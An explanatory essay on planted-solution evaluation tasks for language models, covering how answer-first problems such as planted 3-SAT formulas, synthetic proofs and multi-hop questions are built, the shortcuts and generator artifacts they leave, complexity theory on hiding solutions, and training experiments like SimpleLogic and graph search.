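# What planted-solution evaluation tasks measure about model reasoning

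## What a planted-solution task is

A planted-solution task is a test problem made by choosing the answer first and then writing a problem that has it. The author may be a person or a computer program. Researchers who work on constraint satisfaction, where a solver must assign values to variables without breaking any of the given rules, or constraints, call this planting. *Quiet Planting in the Locked Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2009) describes planting as assigning a value to every variable and then choosing only constraints compatible with those values.

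Test-makers now use this method to evaluate language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. *ASP-Bench* (2026), a collection of puzzles for a model to translate from English into logic programs, uses the term explicitly. For many of the hard puzzles, its builders generated a workable solution and then constructed constraints around it. Most tests of this kind have the same structure but don't use the term. The author knows an answer in advance (the planted solution) and usually expects the solver to follow a certain chain of steps (the planted path). The generator is the program or written procedure that produces the problems. People tend to treat a high score as evidence that the model followed the planted path, but that inference needs more support than it usually gets.

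### Three small constructions

A logic formula might have four variables, w, x, y and z, each either true or false. Each clause in the formula joins three of them with "or", some perhaps negated, and the formula is true only if every clause is true. 3-SAT is the problem of finding values that satisfy all the clauses.

The task's author picks an assignment at random, say w true, x false, y true and z false, and keeps it secret. The author then draws random clauses and discards any that the secret assignment violates. "w or x or z" stays because w is true, but "x or not-y or z" is discarded because all three parts are false. "Not-w or not-x or z" stays because x is false, "not-w or x or y" because y is true, and "x or not-y or not-z" because z is false. Any three variables allow eight patterns of negation, and the secret assignment violates exactly one of them, so the author discards about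 one draw in eight. The four surviving clauses are the test item. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, describe this as perhaps the most natural way to make hard formulas that certainly have a solution, though they go on to criticize it. A solver can try all sixteen assignments of four variables, but 300 variables have about 10^90 assignments.

An author can similarly build a proof backward from its conclusion. The author writes down a conclusion R, which has no meaning yet, and looks for statements that would prove it, such as a fact Q and a rule "if Q, then R". The author places both beneath R in a tree, then does the same for Q, which would follow from "P and S" and the rule "if P and S, then Q". "P and S" follows from P and S taken separately, and the author stops there. The statements with nothing beneath them (P, S and the two rules) become the given facts.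 The three inferences that lead from these facts to R are the planted path.

Next come distractors, rules that resemble the real ones and lead nowhere. Swapping letters in "if P and S, then Q" gives "if P and Q, then S". Adding a condition to "if Q, then R" gives "if Q and T, then R", which is useless because nothing establishes T. The words come last. The author draws them at random, so that knowledge of the world is no help, and shuffles the lines:

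1. If the orchard closes and the bell cracks, the mayor whistles.
2. The ferry is late.
3. If the kettle sings and the ferry is late, the orchard closes.
4. If the kettle sings and the orchard closes, the ferry is late.
5. The kettle sings.
6. If the orchard closes, the mayor whistles.

The question is whether the mayor whistles. Lines 2 and 5 meet the conditions in line 3, so the orchard closes, and line 6 finishes the proof. If the author deletes line 5, the right answer becomes "unknown". *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023) automated this procedure. Its program mixes backward and forward steps, and the number of each controls the tree's depth and number of leaves. The extra-condition distractor comes from a later version of the generator, described in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled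 Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024). That version can add 0 to 20 distractors to a problem.

The remaining construction joins two facts. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" has the answer Hifikepunye Pohamba. Replacing the name in the second question with the description from the first gives "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", a two-hop question with a known answer. *MuSiQue* combines two questions only if the answer to the first is a named entity that appears in the second, the final answer does not appear in the first question, and the two facts come from different paragraphs. The solver usually receives both paragraphs along with irrelevant ones. People can also write such questions without starting from ready-made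 ones. For BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, they started from obscure facts.

### Answer first or problem first

Each of these constructions is planted in the strict sense, because the answer existed before the problem. Many generators sample a problem first and then compute its answer, which is planting only in a loose sense.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) compare the two orders in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using a small problem about six statements, A to F. In the loose order, the program samples the facts B and C and three rules: A and B give D, B gives E, and B and C give F. It then works out that B, C, E and F are true and that A and D have no proof. In the strict order, the program first labels B, C, E and F true and A and D false. It then picks B and C as facts and samples rules that agree with those labels. Both orders can produce the same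 problem, but they differ in how often they produce each kind of problem.

Integration in calculus is a more familiar case. *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (Lample and Charton, 2019) calls the two orders forward and backward generation, which are now the usual names. In forward generation, a program samples a random function, tries to integrate it with algebra software, and discards it if the software fails. Backward generation starts from the answer. For example, the program might choose x sin x, differentiate it, and set the problem "integrate sin x + x cos x". Differentiation is fast and always works, so backward generation never fails to produce a problem.

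CLadder, which generates questions about cause and effect, is planted in the loose sense. Capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the author builds a flaw into a system and hides a string behind it, are planted in the strict sense. The two senses should be treated together when interpreting a score, because in both the author knows the intended route to the answer. For the proof and the two-hop question, that route is a list of steps. For the formula, the author knows only a solution and the kind of work that finding one should take, which is searching among assignments.

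### Why test-makers like the design

One advantage of planting a solution is that the problem is guaranteed to have an answer. Achlioptas and colleagues explain that this matters when testing programs that search for solutions without covering every possibility. Without that guarantee, when such a program finds nothing, the tester cannot tell whether it missed a solution or none existed. An exhaustive solver could check beforehand that a solution exists, but only for formulas small enough for it to handle, whereas planting a solution guarantees one at any size.

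Grading also takes little work. Anyone can check a proposed assignment by reading through the clauses, or an integral by differentiating it. Checking is safer than comparing with the planted answer, because problems often have valid solutions other than the planted one. For example, setting w false and x true satisfies every clause of the four-clause formula above, whatever the values of y and z. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) handles this by using solver software to list every valid solution to puzzles such as Sudoku, and accepting any of them.

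Real-world problems are also scarce, and a fixed list of them becomes less useful as a test once it is on the internet and in the next model's training data. A generator takes a few parameters and a random seed and returns a new problem each time. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that each task has more than 10^15 possible problems, and calculate that the chance of a new one matching anything in a collection of fewer than 10^12 items is below one in a thousand.

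The tester can also make problems gradually harder by changing parameters such as the depth of a proof, the number of hops or the number of variables. *seqBench* (2025), which generates maze problems, has settings for how many steps a solution takes, how often the solver must double back and how much noise surrounds the useful information. Testers can't make a natural problem harder in this way without changing other things about it.

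### From a score to an ability

Suppose a model gets 95 percent of the kettle-and-mayor problems right. People usually infer that it carried out the planted steps, or something equivalent, and can therefore reason deductively at that depth. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) ask what anyone can reliably infer from a high score on CLadder, and the same question applies to all planted-solution tasks. The usual inference requires at least four assumptions.

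A planted-solution task assumes that there is no shortcut, meaning a way to get the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Backward generation is prone to an especially obvious kind of shortcut, in which the answer remains visible in the problem. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) give an example with polynomials in *Global Lyapunov functions*. It is easy to choose the roots 3, 5 and 7 and write down 2(X² + 1)(X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7), but a solver can read the roots directly from the factors. Multiplied out, the same polynomial is 2X⁵ − 30X⁴ + 144X³ − 240X² + 142X − 210. They consider this form free of clues, which is slightly too strong. After division by 2 the last term is −105, and any whole-number root must divide it, which leaves sixteen candidates to try. Few mathematicians would call that cheating, since it is a textbook method for finding roots. Whether a quick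 method counts as a shortcut depends on what the test claims to measure, which test-makers do not always state clearly enough to decide.

Other shortcuts come from generator artifacts, which are regularities left by the production process that help predict the answer. For example, the two ways of making integration problems produce problems and answers of different lengths. In Lample and Charton's data, forward-generated problems average about 19 symbols and their answers about 50, while backward-generated problems average about 70 symbols and their answers about 21. A solver could therefore use the generator's identity to estimate the answer's length without doing any calculus.

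A high score also has to mean that the problems were hard. A difficulty setting describes the solution the author had in mind, but the inference needs a difficulty floor, which is the least work that every problem requires of any solver who gets it right. A problem can accidentally have a shorter solution than the author intended. If a careless distractor program added the line "If the kettle sings, the mayor whistles" to the list above, a problem labelled three steps deep would have a one-step proof. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by defining the depth of a provable statement as the depth of its shallowest proof, whatever route the generator took.

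Trivedi and colleagues use a simple model to express the worry that a model can skip hops in a multi-hop question. Let p be the probability that a model answers any single hop correctly, given the earlier results, and treat the hops as independent. A model that works through all k hops then succeeds with probability at most p^k. Let r be the probability of answering the last hop without the earlier results. A model that skips to the last hop can succeed with probability as high as r, regardless of the number of hops. If p is 0.9 and there are four hops, working through them all succeeds about 66 percent of the time, so skipping to the last hop is more successful if r is 0.7. The designer therefore wants r well below p^k, which is harder to achieve with more hops because p^k shrinks while r stays the same.

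A generator's method can also make all of its problems easier than intended. Alfarano and colleagues wanted problems about Lyapunov functions, which certify that a physical or mathematical system is stable and which nobody knows how to find in general. The obvious backward method is to choose such a function V and define the system as −∇V, the negative of its gradient (its slopes in every direction, with the signs reversed). Every problem made this way is valid, but the solver only has to integrate to find V, which is much easier than the task the test is meant to measure. They therefore designed a less direct construction that disguises V.

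Next, the score must not come from contamination, which is any exposure to test items, near copies, the generator's patterns or the answer key that raises a model's score without the ability being tested. Using new problems rules out exact copies. Srivastava and colleagues guarantee only this much, and they count general solution strategies learned from similar problems as genuine learning. Clarke and colleagues note that a model that has never seen a particular item may still have learned the patterns of the program that generated it.

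Lastly, planted problems have to resemble the problems people care about, and planting makes some common problems rare. Integrating x³ sin x is ordinary homework, but Lample and Charton note that their backward method would almost never produce it, because the integral is a fifteen-operator expression that random sampling is very unlikely to hit. The kettle problem uses random wording to keep knowledge out, which helps isolate deduction but makes the problem less like the work of a lawyer or an engineer, who also has to decide which facts to look for.

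### Existing, in use, or needed

The absence of shortcuts is the most disputed of the four assumptions, partly because "this test has a shortcut" can mean several things. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) distinguish opportunities for a shortcut in the data from the decision rule a system learns. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) likewise ask separately whether simple features of the wording predict the right answers and whether models rely on them.

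Trivedi and colleagues give an example of a shortcut in HotpotQA, an older collection of two-hop questions. One question asks, in effect, for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The intended solver works out that the author is Kurt Vonnegut and then finds the novel. However, the accompanying paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so the last hop is enough. Anyone can confirm that this shortcut exists by reading the paragraphs, but finding out whether a given model uses it requires testing the model. A tester could change the material that only the intended route needs and see whether the model's answer changes with it.

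Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, warn against concluding that a model uses a shortcut just because one exists. They discuss tests in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and the label can often be predicted from one sentence alone. This predictability, they argue, shows that models might be ignoring the other sentence but is "insufficient to prove that they don't" use it. They compare the model to a person who may learn to do a task properly even from examples that permit cheating.

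Failing to find a shortcut also doesn't prove that there is none. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes an artificial data set with a code word planted in each of the two sentences. The label is fully revealed only by the two words together, so a check that looks at one sentence at a time misses the shortcut.

A model depends on a shortcut if it would fail without it, which is different from merely using it. To test for dependence on the Vonnegut question, a tester could add paragraphs about other satirical novelists, so that only the intended route leads to the right book, and ask again. If the model now fails, it depended on the shortcut. If it still succeeds, it can do the two hops, but it may well have used the shortcut the first time, so its score on the original question was poor evidence of that ability.

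## What theory says about hiding a solution in a problem

Mathematics can sometimes settle whether a shortcut exists. The best-studied case is the logic formula with a planted solution, which physicists and computer scientists have worked on for more than two decades. They found early on that the obvious way of planting a solution also makes it easier to find.

### The trace that naive planting leaves

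Naive planting, the obvious method, produced the four-clause formula in the previous section. It rules out only clauses whose three literals (variables or their negations) are all false under the secret assignment. The seven remaining patterns of true and false contain 21 literals, of which 12 are true, so a literal in the finished formula is true with probability 4/7, or about 57 percent, compared with 50 percent without planting.

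A solver can use this bias by counting each variable's plain and negated appearances and setting the variable to match the more common form. In a formula with ten clauses per variable, each variable appears about 30 times. On average, about 17 of those appearances agree with the secret value, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so the majority is right about 78 percent of the time. At 100 clauses per variable, each variable appears about 300 times, and the majority is right about 99 percent of the time. For a formula with 300 variables, one pass through the clauses would then get all but about two variables right, without searching.

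Those formulas are much denser than the ones usually considered hard. As clauses are added, a random formula with no planted solution goes abruptly from almost certainly having a solution to almost certainly having none. For 3-SAT, this change happens near 4.267 clauses per variable. *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT* (Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová, 2012) notes that the hardest random formulas lie close to this threshold. At that density, a variable appears about 13 times, and the vote is right only about 70 percent of the time.

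In very small formulas the vote can fail completely. The four-clause formula consisted of "w or x or z", "not-w or not-x or z", "not-w or x or y" and "x or not-y or not-z", with w and y secretly true and x and z false. The vote makes w false and x and z true, and it ties on y, so it gets none of the secret values. (Its guess happens to satisfy all four clauses anyway.)

More generally, the bias arises because naive planting can produce a given formula from any assignment that satisfies it. A formula with a thousand solutions is therefore a thousand times as likely to come up as a formula with one. Label-first sampling of logic problems similarly changes which problems come up often. Krzakala and colleagues explain that planted formulas match random ones only when the number of solutions, suitably weighted, hardly varies from one formula to the next.

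### Balancing the clauses

Achlioptas, Jia and Moore proposed hiding two assignments at once, the secret one and its complement, in which every value is flipped. The problem's author discards any clause that either assignment violates, which removes both the all-true and all-false patterns. In the six patterns that remain, 9 of the 18 literals are true, so the majority vote now gives no information about the secret assignment.

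An assignment that gives every clause at least one true and one false literal is called "NAE-satisfying", short for "not all equal" (Coja-Oghlan, Kapetanopoulos and Müller, 2018, *The Replica Symmetric Phase of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*). This rule leaves its own trace, because any two literals in the same clause have opposite truth values two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. This doesn't determine which of the two is true, but a solver can combine many weak hints that one literal is probably the opposite of another. Belief propagation, an algorithm suited to this, keeps an estimate of how likely each variable is to be true and repeatedly updates the estimates from the surrounding clauses.

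Another repair changes how often clauses with one, two or three true literals appear. In naive planting, the proportions are 43, 43 and 14 percent. Barthel and colleagues (2002) and Jia, Moore and Strain (2005) made clauses with a single true literal more common. One version multiplies a clause's probability by a factor γ for each true literal in it. When γ is about 0.618, the proportions become 57, 35 and 7 percent, and exactly half of all literals are true. Jia, Moore and Strain tested three kinds of solver on such formulas and found a range of densities in which all three failed or needed exponentially growing time.

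In *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009) looked for problems where planting a solution changes almost nothing. They called this quiet planting, and their main example was coloring a graph (a network of points and links) so that linked points never share a color. To plant a coloring, each point is given a random color, and random links are then added between points of different colors. Since all the colors play the same role, the number of links at a point is unrelated to its color. They argued that, up to a certain density of links, these graphs have the same properties as random graphs with no planted coloring. In a test with five colors and 100,000 points, a local search program made the same progress on both kinds of graph.

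Even quietly planted colorings are easy to find if there are enough links. With q colors, belief propagation converges to the planted coloring once points average more than (q − 1)² links, which is 16 for five colors. With three colors, the planted problem is easy at every density. Krzakala and Zdeborová cautioned that their results did not cover random satisfiability.

Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová extended quiet planting to satisfiability in 2012. It requires half of all literals to be true, a condition the γ = 0.618 recipe meets. But they found that this recipe makes easy 3-SAT formulas. Below about 3 clauses per variable, the formulas are too sparse to be difficult, and above that, belief propagation moves toward the planted solution. The earlier experiments had used solvers that were unsuited to these formulas.

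Their equations also indicate how to hide a solution better. Suppose a share p of the clauses have exactly two true literals, and the other shares are set so that half of all literals are true. For 3-SAT, the planted solution then becomes easy to find at a density of 3/(8p²) clauses per variable, according to their formula. Hiding an assignment with its complement makes p one-half, which gives a density of 1.5. The γ recipe gives 3.0. If p is 15 percent, the density rises to 16.7, well above the 4.267 at which random formulas stop having solutions. Between 4.267 and 16.7, the only solutions are close to the planted assignment, and belief propagation and local search should take exponential time to find them. Barthel and colleagues had already identified such a hard region, but with approximate boundaries.

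The solutions to these formulas are well hidden, but the planting is no longer quiet in the strict sense. A random formula with ten clauses per variable almost never has a solution, so a planted formula at that density differs from it by having one. An author who wants planted formulas to look exactly like random ones has to use lower densities, where the formulas may be easy to solve.

Most of this work relies on the cavity method, a technique from statistical physics whose results are usually right but often unproven. Krzakala and colleagues describe such results as "presumably-exact conjectures". Coja-Oghlan and colleagues later proved many of the physicists' predictions for a broad class of problems, including graph coloring and the not-all-equal version of satisfiability.

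### How many clauses a solver needs

Naive planting leaves a trace in single literals, and balanced planting removes it but leaves one in pairs. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (Feldman, Perkins and Vempala, 2013) extends this progression to a general scale. In the paper's model, whoever plants the solution chooses how likely each pattern of true and false literals is to appear in a clause. The distribution complexity, r, is the smallest number of positions in a clause that a solver must examine together before their truth values stop looking like independent coin flips.

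| Planting method | Clauses with one, two and three true literals | Literals that are true | Pairs with equal truth values | Distribution complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 43%, 43%, 14% | 57% | 43% | 1 |
| Assignment and complement | 50%, 50%, 0% | 50% | 33% | 2 |
| Balanced, γ = 0.618 | 57%, 35%, 7% | 50% | 38% | 2 |
| Balanced, p = 15% | 67.5%, 15%, 17.5% | 50% | 45% | 2 |
| XOR | 75%, 0%, 25% | 50% | 50% | 3 |

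For r of 2 or more, the best general methods need about n^(r/2) clauses to find the planted assignment of n variables, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 variables and r = 3, that is about a million clauses, or 100 per variable. Longer clauses allow higher values of r. With six literals per clause, r can be 6, which raises the requirement to about n³. But the planted assignment is already the only solution once there are on the order of n log n clauses. Between these two clause counts, no known general method finds it quickly.

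Feldman and colleagues proved that a large class of methods, which they call statistical algorithms, can't close this gap. A statistical algorithm has no access to the list of clauses. It uses only averages over them, such as the share of clauses in which variable 17 appears negated, and each average has about the error that a random sample would give. The class covers standard versions of many familiar techniques, including simulated annealing and most convex optimization. A statistical algorithm needs roughly n^r clauses even to tell a planted formula from a random one in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of n). With noticeably fewer clauses, it needs exponential time.

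This bound does not rely on any unproved hypothesis. It is higher than the n^(r/2) clauses that the best methods use, because those methods get more information from each clause than a yes-or-no question allows. When Feldman and colleagues let the algorithm ask questions with many possible answers, the bound nearly matched n^(r/2).

The last row of the table is a famous exception to the bound. In XOR planting, every clause has an odd number of true literals under the secret assignment. Single literals and pairs then look perfectly random, so the formula has the highest distribution complexity possible for three-literal clauses. But requiring an odd number also makes each clause a linear equation. If true is 1, false is 0 and each sum is replaced by its remainder after division by 2, then "w or x or z" becomes w + x + z = 1. A solver can handle these equations by Gaussian elimination, the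 schoolbook method of adding equations together to remove variables.

The four-clause formula works as an example because each of its clauses happens to have exactly one true literal under the secret assignment. The first two clauses both give w + x + z = 1, the third gives w + x + y = 0, and the fourth gives x + y + z = 1. Adding the first equation to the third gives y + z = 1. Putting that into the fourth gives x = 0, so x is false. The other equations then require w and y to be equal and z to be their opposite. This leaves two candidates, one of which is the secret assignment. The majority vote had got every value wrong or tied. With 300 variables, elimination takes on the order of 300³, or 27 million, simple operations, which a computer completes in well under a second.

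A test-maker can block elimination by slightly corrupting the equations. Feldman and colleagues suggest mixing in a small fraction of random constraints. This has a serious drawback for a test-maker, because the secret assignment violates on average one in eight random 3-SAT clauses, and the formula may no longer have a solution. Krzakala and colleagues instead allow a small share of clauses with two true literals, which preserves the solution. They regard such formulas, together with a closely related set by Haanpää and colleagues (2006), as the hardest satisfiable benchmarks they knew.

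Hardness in all these results depends on the type of solver. Problems that are harder for local search can be easier for exhaustive search. Zdeborová and Krzakala studied "locked" problems, in which changing one variable in a satisfied constraint always breaks it. Local search does badly on them because the solutions lie far apart. An exhaustive solver may do comparatively well, since each value it fixes forces many others.

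### Why "hard by construction" needs an assumption

A planting method that defeats every fast solver, known or unknown, requires a one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but hard to run backward on typical outputs. Russell Impagliazzo pointed out in a 1995 survey, *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, that producing hard problems together with their solutions amounts to having such a function. Modern cryptography also depends on one-way functions.

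Hard problems with planted solutions can be generated if and only if one-way functions exist. Suppose a generator turns random numbers into problems with known solutions, and no fast program can solve more than a negligible share of the problems. Then the function from random numbers to problems is one-way, because anyone who could reverse it could find random numbers that produce a given problem, run the generator on them and read off a solution. Conversely, suppose f is a one-way function. An author can pick a random x, compute y = f(x) and ask for any input that f turns into y. The author knows that x is an answer, and a standard translation turns the question into a 3-SAT formula.

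Krzakala and Zdeborová note that hard problems with known solutions would provide good one-way functions. Feldman and colleagues study a candidate one-way function that Oded Goldreich proposed in 2000. It applies a fixed rule to small groups of bits from a secret input. Recovering the input is very similar to finding a planted assignment, and their lower bound is evidence that the function is secure when the rule is suitable.

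Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If it can, every planted formula is easy, at least in the sense of polynomial time. Proving that it can't would still not show that test-makers can generate hard problems with known solutions. Impagliazzo described a possible world, which he called Pessiland, in which typical problems of some kinds are hard but nobody can produce hard ones together with their solutions.

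So any claim that a planted test is, by construction, hard for every efficient solver rests on an unproved assumption. The assumption may be reasonable, since people trust similar ones whenever they use encryption. But it concerns a particular way of planting, and the XOR example shows that a method can produce problems that pass many statistical checks and can still be solved quickly.

### The refutation of October 2026

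The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about 3-SAT, turned out to be false in October 2026. Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The hypothesis was that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on the worst formulas with n variables. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that runs faster than this. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model found the core of that algorithm with no human input, and the result has a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

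In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) give the new running time as 2 to the power of a constant times n log log n/√(log n). The factor log log n/√(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any fixed c > 0. But the factor shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant left out, it is still about 0.97 at a million variables.

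The algorithm works on every 3-SAT formula, including planted ones, so no way of planting a solution, however quiet, can make 3-SAT exponentially hard. This doesn't conflict with the lower bound of Feldman and colleagues, because the algorithm reads the clauses themselves and doesn't rely on averages.

Planted 3-SAT could still be extremely hard. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, under which no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with it. One-way functions also remain possible, because inverting them only has to take more than polynomial time, and the new running time is far greater than any polynomial. P versus NP is open too, and *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a December post on the same blog, warns readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

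The refutation makes no practical difference for any formula that a person could write down. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated that even after several improvements, Anthropic's method would overtake the best existing algorithms on general 3-SAT only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. The observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms. The method replaces the formula with a large sum over a network and repeatedly merges groups of the network's nodes. Each round of savings reduces the exponent by only a constant factor but squares the number of nodes the network needs, so useful savings require an enormous formula. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

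### Formulas short enough for a prompt

The formulas researchers give language models have to fit in a prompt, so they are tiny by the standards of this theory. A formula with 20 variables has about a million possible assignments, and an ordinary computer can try them all almost instantly, however quietly the author planted the solution. Results about what happens as the number of variables grows can't establish a minimum difficulty for such a formula.

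The traces are also weaker at this size. Near the 4.267 threshold, a majority vote on a naively planted formula with 20 variables recovers the planted values of about 14. If the votes were independent, it would recover all 20 less than once in a thousand tries. The resulting assignment could still be a useful starting point for a search, and some other solution may be easier to reach than the planted one.

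Tests that ask only whether a formula has a solution could reveal more about the answer if the "yes" formulas are naively planted and the "no" formulas are random. A solver could then tell many of them apart without finding any values, by taking the difference between each variable's plain and negated appearances and adding up the squares of these differences. Planting makes this total larger on average. With 300 variables near the threshold, a typical planted formula scores about three standard deviations above the random average, which is enough to identify most planted formulas. With 20 variables, the gap is less than one standard deviation, so the check would often be wrong on a single formula but would still beat guessing over a whole test.

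These calculations describe programs that count signs, update probabilities or solve equations, and a language model might do none of these things. It could miss a bias that a ten-line program would find, or detect a regularity that the mathematics leaves out, such as the order in which a generator prints its clauses. Finding out which traces a model detects requires experiments on models.

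## Training experiments with two generators for one task

The most direct experiment is to train a model on problems from one generator and test it on problems from another for the same task. The correct procedure is the same for both, so a model that has learned it should do about equally well on either. A model that relies on artifacts of the first generator should do worse on problems from the second, where the artifacts are different.

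### SimpleLogic

Zhang and colleagues ran this experiment on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, and processes text in a stack of layers. In their problems, called SimpleLogic, the model is given facts about Alice ("Alice is smart") and rules ("If smart, evil"), and has to decide whether another adjective must also apply to her. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150 and has up to four times as many rules as adjectives. Each rule has one to three conditions, and the problems are at most six reasoning steps deep.

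Before training anything, they proved that BERT can solve these problems. The textbook method is forward chaining: start with the facts, apply every rule whose conditions hold, add the conclusions to the facts, and repeat. They worked out weights that make BERT's first layer parse the problem and each later layer carry out one round of forward chaining. A 12-layer BERT with these weights solved every problem up to ten steps deep. So if a trained BERT fails, it is because training didn't find the correct procedure, since the network is large enough to carry it out.

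Zhang and colleagues built problems in the two orders described earlier. Their rule-first generator computes the answers last, and their label-first generator fixes them at the start. Either one can produce any SimpleLogic problem, and each supplied 80,000 problems at every depth from zero to six, for a total of 560,000 per generator. Sampling evenly from all possible problems would have been useless, because more than 99.99 percent of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules.

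| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Label-first variant | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

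BERT was nearly perfect on new problems from the generator it had trained on, but on the other generator's problems it sometimes scored little above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Training on both sets together seemed to solve this, but accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2 percent when the researchers adjusted the label-first generator so that problems tended to have more alternative proofs.

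Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT has not learned to reason. This fits the label-first model, which got only 66.9 percent of one-step problems right on the other generator. The conclusion is less clear for the rule-first model, which still got 96.0 percent right at depth 3. It may have learned to apply rules for a few steps and relied on statistical hints for deeper problems. Testing it only on rule-first problems would have been badly misleading, because it got 95.5 percent of those right at depth 6.

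### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

One of these hints is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make new conclusions provable but can never undo a proof, so the answer is "yes" more often for problems with more rules. In the rule-first data, the answer is "yes" for 49.9 percent of problems with 38 rules and 92.7 percent of problems with 80. Unlike the statistical traces of planting, this pattern comes from logic, so it also appears in label-first and evenly sampled problems and should appear in any collection whose author has not deliberately prevented it. But the exact relationship between the number of rules and the answer differs between generators, so a model that has learned it from one will misjudge problems from another.

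Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT used this hint by making a balanced version of the rule-first data, in which about half the answers were "yes" for every number of rules up to 80. The mix of rule counts stayed the same. The original rule-first model's accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5 to 88.3 percent on these problems, so it had been using the number of rules. A new model trained on the balanced data scored 68.1 percent on label-first problems at depth 6, compared with 57.3 for the original model. That is still poor, which suggests the new model had found other hints.

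Removing several hints at once quickly increases the number of problems the author has to generate. Suppose a share p of the problems with some feature, more than half, have the answer "yes". To balance them, the author keeps all the "no" problems and an equal number of "yes" problems, which is 2(1 − p) of the total, and so has to generate 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many problems as the final set needs. Of problems with 15 facts, 90.8 percent have the answer "yes", so the multiple is about 5.5. If the average rule length is also within a certain narrow range, the share rises to 97.5 percent and the multiple to 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules, the share is 99.1 percent and the multiple is 55.6. Balancing rule counts alone required 5.6 million problems and 20 hours on a 40-core computer.

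Zhang and colleagues consider it infeasible to remove all such features. Their calculation assumes that the author filters a random sample, but an author who knows about a feature can avoid it more easily by design. For example, the author could write problems in pairs with the same number of facts and rules, where one answer is "yes" and the other is "no". This doesn't help with features that nobody has thought of, and combinations of features can be too complicated for a person to notice.

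### Searching a graph

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) designed a generator to avoid hints in this way. The model gets a graph with one-way links, a start and a goal, and has to name the next point on a route between them. Some proofs have the same form. Suppose that mammals have fur and are warm-blooded, that anything with fur sheds, and that anything warm-blooded can shiver. The right first step in proving that Alice the mammal can shiver is to conclude that she is warm-blooded. But "Alice has fur" is also a valid conclusion, so a solver working forward has to look two steps ahead to choose between them.

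They define this number, the lookahead, as the length of the correct route or of the longest wrong one, whichever is smaller. A 20-step route can therefore have a lookahead of one if every wrong turn at the start reaches a dead end after one step.

The experiments compared three generators. The naive generator draws links at random, and most of its problems have a lookahead of only one or two. Larger lookaheads are exponentially rarer, so even a large graph can make an easy problem. The star generator puts the start at the center of several straight spokes and the goal at the end of one of them. The balanced generator makes all lookaheads equally common and builds the graphs so that simple heuristics don't help.

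The researchers trained the same six-layer transformer separately on 883 million examples from each generator, with graphs of up to 41 points. The model trained on naive graphs did badly at larger lookaheads, including some it had seen in training, such as five. A test from the naive generator would have mostly hidden this weakness because it would contain so few problems with large lookaheads. The model trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naive ones. The model trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds. But when its training data stopped at a lookahead of 12, it could solve problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14 but no higher.

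To learn how the successful model worked, they also changed its attention weights, which control how information moves between positions in the text, and recorded which changes affected the answer. They used the results to reconstruct the computation for 2,000 problems. For each point in the graph, the model kept a record of other points reachable from it. If point 1's record included point 3, and point 3's record included point 5, the next layer could merge them and add point 5 to point 1's record. The model did this for all points in parallel, and the distance covered could double with each layer. This algorithm accounted for almost all the examples they examined, and they did not find it in an untrained network, so the model's high score reflected a real search procedure.

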